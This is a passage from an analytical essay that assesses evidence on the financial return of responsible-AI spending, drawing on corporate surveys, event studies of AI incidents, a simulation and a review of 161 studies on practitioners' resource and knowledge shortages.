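Executives whose companies monitored their AI in real time were 34% more likely to report that AI had improved revenue growth, and 65% more likely to report cost savings. These are relative differences. In the whole sample, 54% of executives reported better revenue growth. If half of them worked at companies with real-time monitoring, about 62% of that half would have reported better revenue growth, compared with 46% of the rest.

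A longer article on the same survey, EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?*, calls responsible AI "a performance lever" and says the data prove it. Part of its evidence is that companies that had lost more than $10 million to AI risks had 4.5 of ten correct controls on average, while those that had lost $1 million or less had 6.4. The article does not adjust for company size, although a very large company has more AI systems that can go wrong and more money to lose. Only 12% of the executives could match the right controls to five AI risks, so their reports of which controls their companies had may also be unreliable.

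PwC, another large accounting and consulting firm, has tried to measure results as well as opinions. Its *Want ROI from AI?* (2026) compared the revenue and efficiency gains that 1,217 companies in 25 sectors got from AI, adjusting for differences between sectors. PwC found that gains at the most "AI fit" companies were 7.2 times as high as at the others. But governance and risk is only one of six foundations of AI fitness, alongside strategy, investment, data and technology, workforce, and innovation, so a company with excellent data and an average ethics programme could score well. ITPro reported that in PwC's survey of chief executives, companies with strong AI foundations were three times more likely to report meaningful financial returns. Those foundations also combined responsible-AI frameworks with general technology.

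PwC (2025) surveyed 310 US business leaders at director level or above, and 58% said responsible AI improves return on investment (ROI) and efficiency. But the question began "What do you think are the biggest benefits organizations can gain", so a leader whose own company had gained nothing could honestly choose that answer. PwC still concluded that companies investing in responsible AI "are realizing measurable returns". Jennifer Kosar, PwC's US AI assurance leader, described the finding more accurately in *Driving value through Responsible AI*, where she said such work "can enhance" ROI.

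The IBM Institute for Business Value's October 2025 trust report comes closest to comparing ethics spending with profit. The 915 executives surveyed estimated the share of their AI budget spent on ethics, including training, tools, staff, consultants and research, and how much AI had changed their business unit's operating profit. The top quarter of companies spent at least 10% of their AI budget on ethics, and the bottom quarter 5% or less. The estimated change in profit from AI was 34% higher in the top quarter than in the bottom quarter in 2023, and 30% higher on average over two years.

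The differences are also smaller than these percentages suggest. IBM's chart of the changes in profit runs only from 0% to 9%, so a 34% difference could mean that AI raised profit by 8% in one group and 6% in the other. IBM concedes that ethics spending explains "only a relatively modest portion" of AI's benefits, and that the link most likely has to do with how mature a company's use of AI is. In IBM's 2022 study, companies that gave AI ethics more importance reported more trust from customers and employees, but IBM found it hard to isolate the effect.

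### How a worthless programme can look profitable

IBM's remark about maturity points to the main weakness in all these comparisons, which is that successful companies can afford more governance.

Suppose AI raises operating profit by 8% at 50 companies that use it well and by 5% at 50 weaker ones. Suppose also that a full governance programme has no effect on profit, but 40 of the strong companies buy one and only 10 of the weak companies do.

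| | With a full programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Strong companies | 40, each gaining 8% | 10, each gaining 8% |
| Weak companies | 10, each gaining 5% | 40, each gaining 5% |
| **Average gain** | **7.4%** | **5.6%** |

A survey would find that companies with the programme gained 32% more, almost the same as IBM's difference, even though the programme did nothing. Even if the programme did harm, costing each buyer half a percentage point of profit, the buyers' average gain would be 6.9%, still 23% higher than everyone else's. Comparing strong companies only with strong ones, and weak with weak, would show the programme's actual effect, but a researcher would first need a good measure of strength that didn't depend on the governance programme.

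Surveys are even less reliable when the same person reports both how well a company monitors its AI and how much money the AI makes. An optimistic executive may overstate both, while a gloomy one at another company may understate both. The two answers will then be correlated across the sample even if monitoring has no effect. IBM's regression analysis has this problem, because it tests whether executives who credited ethics programmes with lower regulatory costs also perceived a higher return on AI.

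None of this shows that the true return is zero. Some or all of the 34% could be a real effect, but there is no way to tell from the surveys how much, if any, is.

### A simulated return of 4%

PwC has also tried to calculate the return without relying on company results. In *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo (2025) report that the top reason executives gave for forgoing responsible-AI measures in the firm's 2024 US survey was that they could not quantify the effects. This supports the practitioners' complaint more directly than the 2021 survey did, since Morley and colleagues did not list that reason among the disadvantages respondents could choose.

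One study used a computer simulation with 22 variables to compare two sets of imaginary companies. The first set spent just enough on AI safeguards to comply with the law, and the second spent an extra 10% of its AI budget on a fuller programme. Over five simulated years, the second set had up to 50% fewer incidents and up to 4% higher valuations than the first.

The researchers had little data on how often AI incidents happen, so they estimated the rate. The AI Incident Database had 233 reports for 2024, and about a million medium-sized and large organisations use AI, which gives a yearly rate of 0.02%. They assumed that people report only one publicised incident in ten, which raises the rate to 0.2%, and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones, which raises it to 2%. In the simulation, public trust falls by at least 20% immediately after an incident, but on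 these assumptions only about one incident in eleven becomes public, and the public can't lose trust over incidents it never hears about.

Even with a 2% annual chance of an incident, avoided incidents explain little of the 4% gain. A simulated company without the fuller programme recovers 90% of its value within 25 weeks of an incident, so its lasting loss is under 10%. The average annual loss from incidents is therefore less than 0.2% of the company's value, or about 1% over the five years, and preventing every incident would save no more than that. The rest of the gain would have to come mainly from what PwC calls a "trust halo", a benefit that appears even when no incident occurs. PwC describes the results as "directional rather than exact", and the direction depends on the assumed strength of the links from responsible AI to trust and from trust to value.

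### Share prices after AI failures

Event studies use share prices, which don't depend on executives' opinions of their own programmes. Researchers estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved in the days around a piece of news, usually from their past relationship with the market, and subtract this from how they actually moved. The sum of the daily differences is the cumulative abnormal return. If a share falls 3% over a few days in which it would normally have fallen 1%, the cumulative abnormal return is −2%.

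*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. A much smaller study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), reported an average short-term loss of 21.04% at five US banks and financial firms, and a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. With only five firms, one firm's very bad week can change the average by several percentage points. The firms with incidents also had lower operating cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than others, but this may be because struggling firms are more likely to have AI failures.

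For comparison, *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?* (Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat, 2023) reviewed event studies of other corporate scandals, from pollution to sexual harassment, and found that shares generally fell by about 1% to 2%. The choice between these estimates can decide whether the bank's bias test looks worthwhile. If the bank is worth $1 billion, a 1% fall is $10 million, so the $100,000 test would break even if it lowered the chance of a scandal by one percentage point. With a 21% fall, it would need to lower the chance by only about 0.05 points, and with the $2 million loss used in earlier examples, by 5 points.

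Méndez-Suárez and colleagues studied 31 fines of at least €450,000 that European regulators imposed on listed companies under the GDPR between 2020 and 2022. They measured stock returns from five days before each decision to five days after it. They concluded that some companies and their shareholders had become immune to fines and treated them as a price for doing business. Meta and its subsidiaries received four of the fines, totalling €912 million.

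The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers counted these fines as punishments for unethical AI, though a company can break data-protection law without using AI, and the sample includes British Airways, H&M and Volkswagen. Investors may also have expected a fine long before the decision, so the announcement gave them no new information. The study's table also appears to misdate some large fines. Ireland's regulator announced its €225 million fine against WhatsApp on 2 September 2021, but the table gives that date to a €17 million fine against Meta and puts the WhatsApp fine in March 2022. The dates of Amazon's €746 million and €2 million fines also look swapped. Using the wrong dates would make any reaction to the largest fines very hard to detect.

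Event studies of incidents measure the cost of failure, but not how much ethics spending lowers the chance of it.

### Did investors reward careful companies when ChatGPT appeared?

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, come closer to answering this question by comparing companies that manage risk well with those that don't. They reasoned that the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made investors suddenly aware of both the promise and the dangers of AI. If investors thought good risk management would protect a company, its shares should have done better than those of a company with similar prospects that managed risk badly.

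The researchers measured risk management by ESG scores, which rating firms give companies for their environmental, social and governance performance. All the scores dated from before the release. The sample covered listed US companies outside the technology sector, because the researchers wanted companies that use AI rather than develop it. In the two weeks around the release, shares in the lowest-rated fifth of companies had an abnormal return of −2.9%, compared with about +1.0% for the highest-rated fifth.

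Several other results support the researchers' explanation. The relationship was much stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and the social part of the score, especially privacy and data security, accounted for it. The price of insurance against a very large fall in the share price also rose more for companies with poor scores. Financial analysts changed their profit forecasts similarly for the two groups, which suggests that investors had become more worried about rare disasters rather than ordinary earnings. Low-rated companies lagged again in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman.

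The study also suggests which companies gain most from better management. In its model, the probability of an AI disaster is:

p = p₀ + η × z × (1 − s)²

Here p₀ is the risk a company faces without AI, z is how much AI it uses, s is the quality of its risk management from 0 to 1, and η is a constant that sets how strongly z and s matter. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers (1 − s)² from 0.64 to 0.25, while raising it from 0.7 to 1 lowers it only from 0.09 to 0, so the same improvement helps a badly managed company over four times as much. The share prices fit this pattern. After adjusting for other differences, the lowest-rated fifth of companies did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, but the gaps among the better-rated companies were small and not statistically significant. IBM's survey, by contrast, suggests that profit keeps rising with ethics spending at every level.

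An ESG score, however, is a very indirect measure of ethics investment because it covers a company's conduct in general. A bank could run a $100,000 bias test without changing its score. All the companies also shared one event date, so other news in those two weeks could have affected low-rated companies differently.

Later share returns are harder to reconcile with the idea that investors reward care. Among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the lowest-rated shares and bet against the highest-rated ones would have earned about 55% between January 2023 and December 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for holding riskier shares. Some compensation makes sense, because investors who fear a disaster will pay less for a share, and those who buy at the lower price earn more if the disaster doesn't happen.

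But the 55% is far too large for the initial fall to explain. If investors expect 8% a year from a company with steady profits and its price drops by 4%, the expected return rises to about 8.3%, which adds less than one percentage point over two years. Most of the 55% must have come from something else, such as luck or unexpectedly good results at the low-rated companies. Weak risk management did not end up costing money to shareholders who held on through 2024.

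Investors can react only to harms that they hear about and expect someone to pay for. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved. The filings covered system failures far more often than harms to society, and disclosure appeared to catch up with the incidents only where someone could hold the company to account. The omitted incidents may have cost the companies nothing, which would make them pure externalities, or they may have created financial risks that the companies failed to disclose. The researchers propose linking the incidents to fines, lawsuits and share returns to find out which.

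### What customers say they would pay

Customers could make ethics work profitable by paying more for a product they trust or by choosing it over a rival's. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI help in nine areas of life and work. The median monthly amount ranged from $2 for mental health and emotional support to $8.99 for professional support. People who trusted AI more were more likely to say they would pay something, but trust was not significantly related to the amount.

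For monthly payments, greater trust multiplied the odds of paying by 1.52. If half of a less trusting group would subscribe, about 60% of a more trusting group would. At $5 a month, a company with 1,000 potential customers would earn about $500 more each month from the extra subscribers, but it could not charge the existing ones a higher price.

That reading is optimistic because the study did not vary how responsibly a product worked. People who like AI may both trust it and want to buy it. The question was also about trust in AI, not in one company. If responsible work raises trust in AI generally, competitors gain subscribers too, as in the earlier example of the two banks.

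*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), a privacy experiment, shows that people react to how a company uses data, but not how much that reaction affects revenue. Participants chose whether to use an AI-personalised shopping basket. Some versions of the task involved data about their preferences or sensitive information, while another used neutral wording. In a questionnaire afterwards, feelings of betrayal were about one point higher in the versions with personal data, from a baseline of about 2.8. A customer who feels betrayed may leave, stay and complain, or do nothing, and only leaving clearly costs the company revenue.

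Business customers sound more willing to pay. In a survey that HFS Research, a technology analyst firm, ran in August and September 2026, 73% of decision-makers said they would pay more than the cost of raw computing infrastructure for a fully managed service that included responsibility for governance. EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* notes that this was a stated preference, not a purchase. Any managed service also costs more than raw infrastructure, so these respondents may have wanted someone to run their systems and cared little about governance. Rackspace, which conducted the study with HFS, sells managed AI services.

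### AI spending without a proven return

The same HFS survey covered the business results of AI itself. The respondents were 502 senior decision-makers at companies that had at least $100 million in revenue and were already running AI pilots or larger programmes. Only 33% said their main AI programme had met or exceeded its business case. While 58% reported a more productive workforce, 21% reported a measurable increase in revenue.

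The companies where AI was part of standard operations did best, with 56% meeting or exceeding their business case. HFS warned that this did not show that maturity caused better returns, because the figures came from separate groups of companies. The same warning would also have been useful with EY's and PwC's results on responsible AI.

Other surveys of AI spending are no more encouraging. PwC's *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (2026) reports that 56% of chief executives had seen neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. PwC suggests that a lack of risk management may be limiting returns, since only 51% had a formal approach to AI risk. Grant Thornton's *The AI proof gap* (2026), based on a survey of 950 business leaders, also names governance failures as a leading cause of disappointing results. Both accounting firms sell governance advice, so they benefit from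 these explanations, and neither survey rules out the simpler possibility that many AI projects were poor ideas.

Investors have not seen a clear return either. Kurter and Bhatti, in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, examined 138 announcements of AI investment by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies between 2019 and 2023. They found only a marginal effect on share prices.

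Yet companies kept spending on AI. TechRepublic's *IBM Study of AI ROI* describes chief executives who remained committed to AI despite disappointing results and difficulty measuring them. *Businesses boost AI spending as governance lags behind* (Bacudo, October 2026) reports on a survey of 185 people who lead business transformation programmes. Over a year, the share who named unclear returns as a barrier to adopting AI rose from 23% to 38%, while the share of organisations increasing their AI investment grew by 46%.

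Adoption of governance policies grew much more slowly, by 7%, to 46% of organisations. Another 27% had no policy and no plan for one. A policy costs little compared with an AI programme, so a shortage of money probably didn't stop most of those organisations from adopting one.

Unclear returns therefore can't be the only reason ethics budgets fail, or they would have stopped much AI spending too. Managers must have some other reason for tolerating more uncertainty when they spend on AI than when they spend on making it safe or fair.

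One answer is that AI has a larger possible gain. Suppose an AI programme costs $1 million and has a one-in-three chance of bringing in $5 million, and otherwise brings in nothing. It will probably fail, but its expected benefit is about $1.67 million, an ROI of 67%. The bank's bias test has an ROI of 20% on the favourable estimate, and it can never save more than the scandal would have cost. A manager who funds the programme and rejects the test may be objecting to the test's lower expected return, even if the stated objection is that nobody can measure that return.

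However, the $5 million and the one-in-three chance are estimates, probably made by the person who wants to run the programme. If the true chance is 15%, the programme loses $250,000 on average. A finance chief who accepts this guess but asks the bias tester for proof is applying a double standard, as did the company where James interned. The AI programme does have one legitimate advantage, which is that its business case includes a forecast the company can later check against sales or hours saved. HFS's respondents knew from such checks that theirs had fallen short.

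According to the IBM Institute for Business Value, companies planned to double the share of AI spending that goes to ethics between 2023 and 2026. The share was 7% in 2024, above the 4.3% that executives had projected in an earlier survey, though different people answered the two surveys, which may explain part of the gap. In the 2025 survey, 60% of respondents still called a lack of money a key obstacle. IBM describes a vicious cycle in which companies struggle to justify investing in ethical practices because they haven't yet demonstrated their value. Its spending figures suggest that many companies fund ethics anyway, without having solved the measurement problem.

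The easier standard for AI may not last. EY (2026) reported in July that most senior leaders in its US survey were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers charge for using a model. Closer scrutiny of AI spending would bring the standards for AI and ethics closer together, but it could still hurt ethics teams funded by a share of the AI budget. A company that spends 7% of a $10 million AI budget on ethics spends $700,000. If switching to cheaper models cuts the AI budget by $2 million and the percentage stays the same, the ethics team loses $140,000 but has just as many systems to check.

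## What 161 studies show about resources, 2019 to 2026

A smaller budget hurts an ethics team most if the team was already short of people and time. Researchers have asked practitioners about such shortages for years, mostly in small studies. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues published a review of 161 of these studies. More than 120 mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. How conclusive this is depends on how the reviewers found the studies and what they counted.

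### How the researchers found and read the studies

Deng and colleagues started with 45 papers they already knew. They then searched four computer science databases for papers that combined a topic such as fairness or safety with a method such as interviews. Broader databases, including one for medicine, returned too many results to read, so they looked at the first 300 for each search and then searched the journals where relevant papers had appeared. Finally, they followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new.

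Each study had to be peer-reviewed and to gather evidence from people who work on AI in industry. The search covered publications from 2018 to August 2025, but the earliest that qualified came out in 2019. The number of qualifying studies grew from two that year to 49 in 2024.

Two of the nine researchers took notes on every paper and sorted the notes into themes. The others tested the themes on a few papers, and the group revised the themes. The first two then worked through the rest of the papers. They did not use generative AI for the reading. The 161 studies include the early ones by Holstein, Madaio, Rakova and their colleagues.

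### Staff, time and money

Practitioners described responsible-AI teams as severely understaffed. The teams lacked designers, policy specialists and people who talk to users, and people in those jobs often had little job security. Managers tended to keep engineers building models, which left few people able to test the models for fairness. Ethics staff took on work outside their job descriptions to fill the gaps, which was a major cause of burnout according to many studies.

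They also had to work within schedules and budgets set by product teams. Some could have analyzed a system for bias in more depth but had time for only a superficial check. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. In two of the studies, teams wanted outside specialists to help evaluate a model but had too little money to recruit them, and the timetables didn't match.

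Shortages like these can lower the return on the work. The bank's $100,000 bias test had an ROI of 20% because it cut the chance of a $2 million scandal by six percentage points. Suppose the bank pays for only half the test. The rushed version finds only the obvious problems and cuts the chance of a scandal by one percentage point. The bank has spent $50,000 for an expected benefit of $20,000, an ROI of −60%. A finance chief who saw that figure might reject the full test as well.

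Some practitioners said their colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. Those who stayed worried that their work was turning into box-ticking.

Start-ups had even more trouble than large companies because they were under pressure to survive and had no dedicated teams. But three of the six studies that Deng and colleagues cite for this are the ones by Bessen, by Crockett, and by Hopkins and Booth, so the review partly repeats the existing evidence on small firms and doesn't independently confirm it.

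### How a team can grow and still fall behind

The review also records progress. In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on one worried person or followed a public incident. Many studies published after 2023 describe companies with established testing procedures, and some developers now test out of habit. A dozen studies mention specialised jobs, such as responsible-AI engineers, designers and policy analysts. Two found that good documentation now counts towards some people's performance targets, which is close to what Rakova's interviewees hoped for in 2019.

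However, Deng and colleagues cite only two studies to support their statement that dedicated roles have eased the staffing shortage. Practitioners still reported far fewer people working on responsible AI than on building the models.

The number of jobs can grow while a shortage continues if the work grows faster than the team. Suppose the bank had one bias tester and eight AI systems in 2021. At 1,600 working hours a year, she could spend 200 hours on each system. By 2025 the bank had three testers but 48 systems, so they could spend only 100 hours on each.

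Newer systems can also take longer to test. A tester can compare a loan model's approvals and rejections across groups, but a chatbot can write almost anything, and practitioners in several recent studies struggled to define a fair answer.

Hiring testers also creates work for engineers. If the three testers find 20 problems a year and each problem takes 300 hours to fix, the fixes require 6,000 hours a year, or almost four full-time engineers. Product managers usually control those hours, so the testers, like the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed, may find problems they can measure but not fix. In regulated fields such as finance and health care, some companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

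Some of the growth may also reflect whom researchers interview. In 2019 they often had to find volunteers because few people had ethics in their job titles. Now they can recruit people who do, and those people will describe dedicated roles. Better evidence would be a count of filled posts at the same companies over several years, ideally with the number of AI systems each company runs.

### Counting papers instead of people

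A paper can mention a shortage without measuring it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. If only one practitioner in 20 would complain that responsible-AI work gets too little priority, and every study interviewed 27 practitioners chosen at random, about 75% of the studies (121 of 161) would include at least one complaint. That is roughly what the review found. If researchers reported the problem only when three or more interviewees raised it, complaints from 14% of practitioners would be enough to produce the same count.

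The true share is probably higher, as Holstein's survey suggests, but the number of papers can't establish it.

The complaint persisted after the early studies. Of the 161 papers, 54 came out before 2023. Even if all 54 mentioned the low priority of ethics work, at least 67 of the 107 later papers (63%) must have mentioned it too. Some of the later papers rely on interviews from 2022 or earlier, so the complaint may have faded a little more than the publication dates suggest.

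A low priority also doesn't show that the work has a low return. Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, so the review offers almost no evidence of what happens when a company gives a team more people or money.

The studies cover some places and companies much better than others. Only nine included participants from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the share of studies with participants in the United States, about 80% and 38%, so neither is reliable. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, not generative AI. The evidence is also thin for some of the companies that spend the most on AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

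Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, which might make them more likely to see progress. All nine have published studies that met the review's criteria, and people who specialise in responsible AI may be more likely to think the field needs more money. The team has compiled a database of the papers for other researchers to use, so someone with neither interest could repeat the count.

### The same practitioners three years later

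Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) conducted 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the 26 people who took part in both rounds felt that AI ethics had become a more important issue by the second.

The same 26 people made the comparison, so a change in the sample can't explain the result. But developers who had left the field, perhaps in frustration, would have been harder to interview again. ChatGPT also appeared between the two rounds and made AI ethics a much more public subject. A developer could truthfully say that everyone now takes the issue more seriously and still have no more time to work on it.

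*Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports a larger survey that compares people in different jobs. It was conducted in August and September 2024 and covered 414 people in 43 countries, of whom 307 had experience developing AI. Of those 307, 68% said they considered ethical principles "always" or "often" in their work.

About 60% of managers said their company trained employees in AI ethics, 55% said it had an ethics committee, and 52% said it regularly audited its systems for compliance with ethical principles. When Baldwin and colleagues asked who was mainly responsible for following the principles, 64% named the development team and 43% the ethics committee (they could choose more than one). So even in companies with a committee, much of the work may still fall to developers who have launch dates to meet.

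The survey also asked requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do, how ethical requirements affected their projects. Twenty of the 34 said the requirements improved the outcome, ten said they got in the way and three saw no effect. These answers are opinions, not measurements of profit, but they count against the idea that practitioners generally see ethics as a burden.

These results are more positive than those of most interview studies, partly because the questions were about what people and companies do, and respondents could easily tick a box for training without saying how much there was. Two-thirds of the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Prolific could not select them by job, so the survey relied on self-reported jobs. Average pay for taking the survey was $12.58 an hour, which may not attract many senior managers.

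### Is the bigger shortage money or knowledge?

If practitioners mainly lack knowledge, a company could get more from its ethics budget by training them, and the difficulty of proving a return would matter less. Deng and colleagues count more than 120 studies in which even people assigned to responsible-AI work lacked the expertise for it. They report the same rounded figure for low priority, so at least 81 of the 161 studies must mention both problems, and the counts are no basis for ranking one above the other.

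Practitioners in surveys more often name a lack of knowledge as the top challenge. Deng and colleagues cite six papers as evidence that a lack of knowledge and training is often the top challenge. Baldwin and colleagues describe another study, by Khan and colleagues, in which developers and lawyers named a lack of ethical knowledge and unclear regulations as the biggest challenges.

In interviews in Switzerland, by contrast, economic obstacles came up most often. For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people between June and September 2024 and discussed the results with 13 workshop participants. Companies frequently had no budget for responsible AI, or underestimated how much time and money it would take. One interviewee said a company could not finish the work in a couple of weeks by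 bringing in some experts.

Viganò and colleagues also rated these economic obstacles as the easiest to observe, because a company can estimate the costs, hours and opportunity cost with some confidence. They still recommended developing clear measures of the return, which suggests that the costs were easier to see than the benefits.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in who was asked. Nine of the 11 Swiss interviewees worked in responsible AI, so they already had much of the knowledge that an ordinary developer lacks. Some worked for ethics consultancies or a compliance provider, whose income depends on clients having a budget. The executives who told IBM that a lack of money was a key obstacle probably work with budgets more often than with fairness software.

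The options a survey offers also affect its results. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed experts in AI safety and ethics about what hindered their research with human participants. They ranked lack of time first, followed by funding and access to participants. These were researchers, not product teams, but their answers show that time can rank above money when a survey lists the two separately. The distinction is less clear in a company, because it pays for most of its employees' time.

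Learning also takes paid time. Suppose an engineer at the bank needs 40 hours to learn a free fairness tool and 20 hours to run the test, but her manager gives her only 20 hours in total. In a survey, she could truthfully choose either "lack of knowledge" or "lack of time". A free course would save the bank a fee, but her 40 hours would still cost $3,750 at the rate used for her colleagues. Guidance that doesn't fit the job adds to the hours. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025), a study of how people had used a data ethics framework, found that limited guidance and organisational barriers left much of the responsibility with individuals.

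New laws can increase both shortages at once. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reports a survey of 15 people about the EU's AI Act. They considered the law highly relevant, but a third described their knowledge of it as "basic", the most common answer. The findings also suggest that organisations expect to spend more time on compliance. Part of that time will go on working out what the law requires.

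Extra money alone would sometimes achieve little. In one study in the review, practitioners tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. This often fails, because a loan model can still infer much of the same information from an applicant's occupation or working hours. In another study, developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant. With another month, either group would mostly have repeated its mistake. By contrast, the practitioners who did only superficial bias checks needed resources more than training.

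Survey data can't easily separate the two explanations. Baldwin and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI laws and standards considered ethics more often in their work. Each extra point of familiarity on a five-point scale went with about a third of a point more on the frequency scale. The knowledge may have changed their behaviour, but a company that pays for training probably also allows time for ethics work, which would produce the same pattern. People's jobs explained only about 3% of the variation in how familiar they were with ethical principles, but 16% of the variation in how often they considered ethics. This suggests what a job rewards or allows affects whether people use what they know.

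The main shortage probably depends on the person. Developers without ethics training often need knowledge first, while specialists more often need time, money and other people's cooperation. No study in the review establishes how common each situation is.

Some disagreements come from neither shortage. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026, *Beyond the principle-practice gap*) interviewed 14 people who work on AI for fighting human trafficking. Nearly all of them worked towards the same social goal, but their professions led them to see different ethical problems. One investigator argued that people who exploit others have no right to privacy and wanted to use as much data as possible. The developer of a support chatbot assumed that an abuser might be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has a quick-exit button and no user accounts, and its sessions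 reset after two hours of inactivity. A bigger budget would let both people do more but would not make them agree about privacy.

A lack of resources was still a problem for some people in the same interviews. A developer building a tool to detect forced labour wanted to spend time with the people who would use it, but the fellowship funding the project didn't provide the resources or contacts, and the developer lost motivation. Another interviewee described small charities that emailed survivors' personal data in unprotected spreadsheets. The charities had little funding and didn't know how to protect the files, so they would have needed both the knowledge and paid time to apply it.
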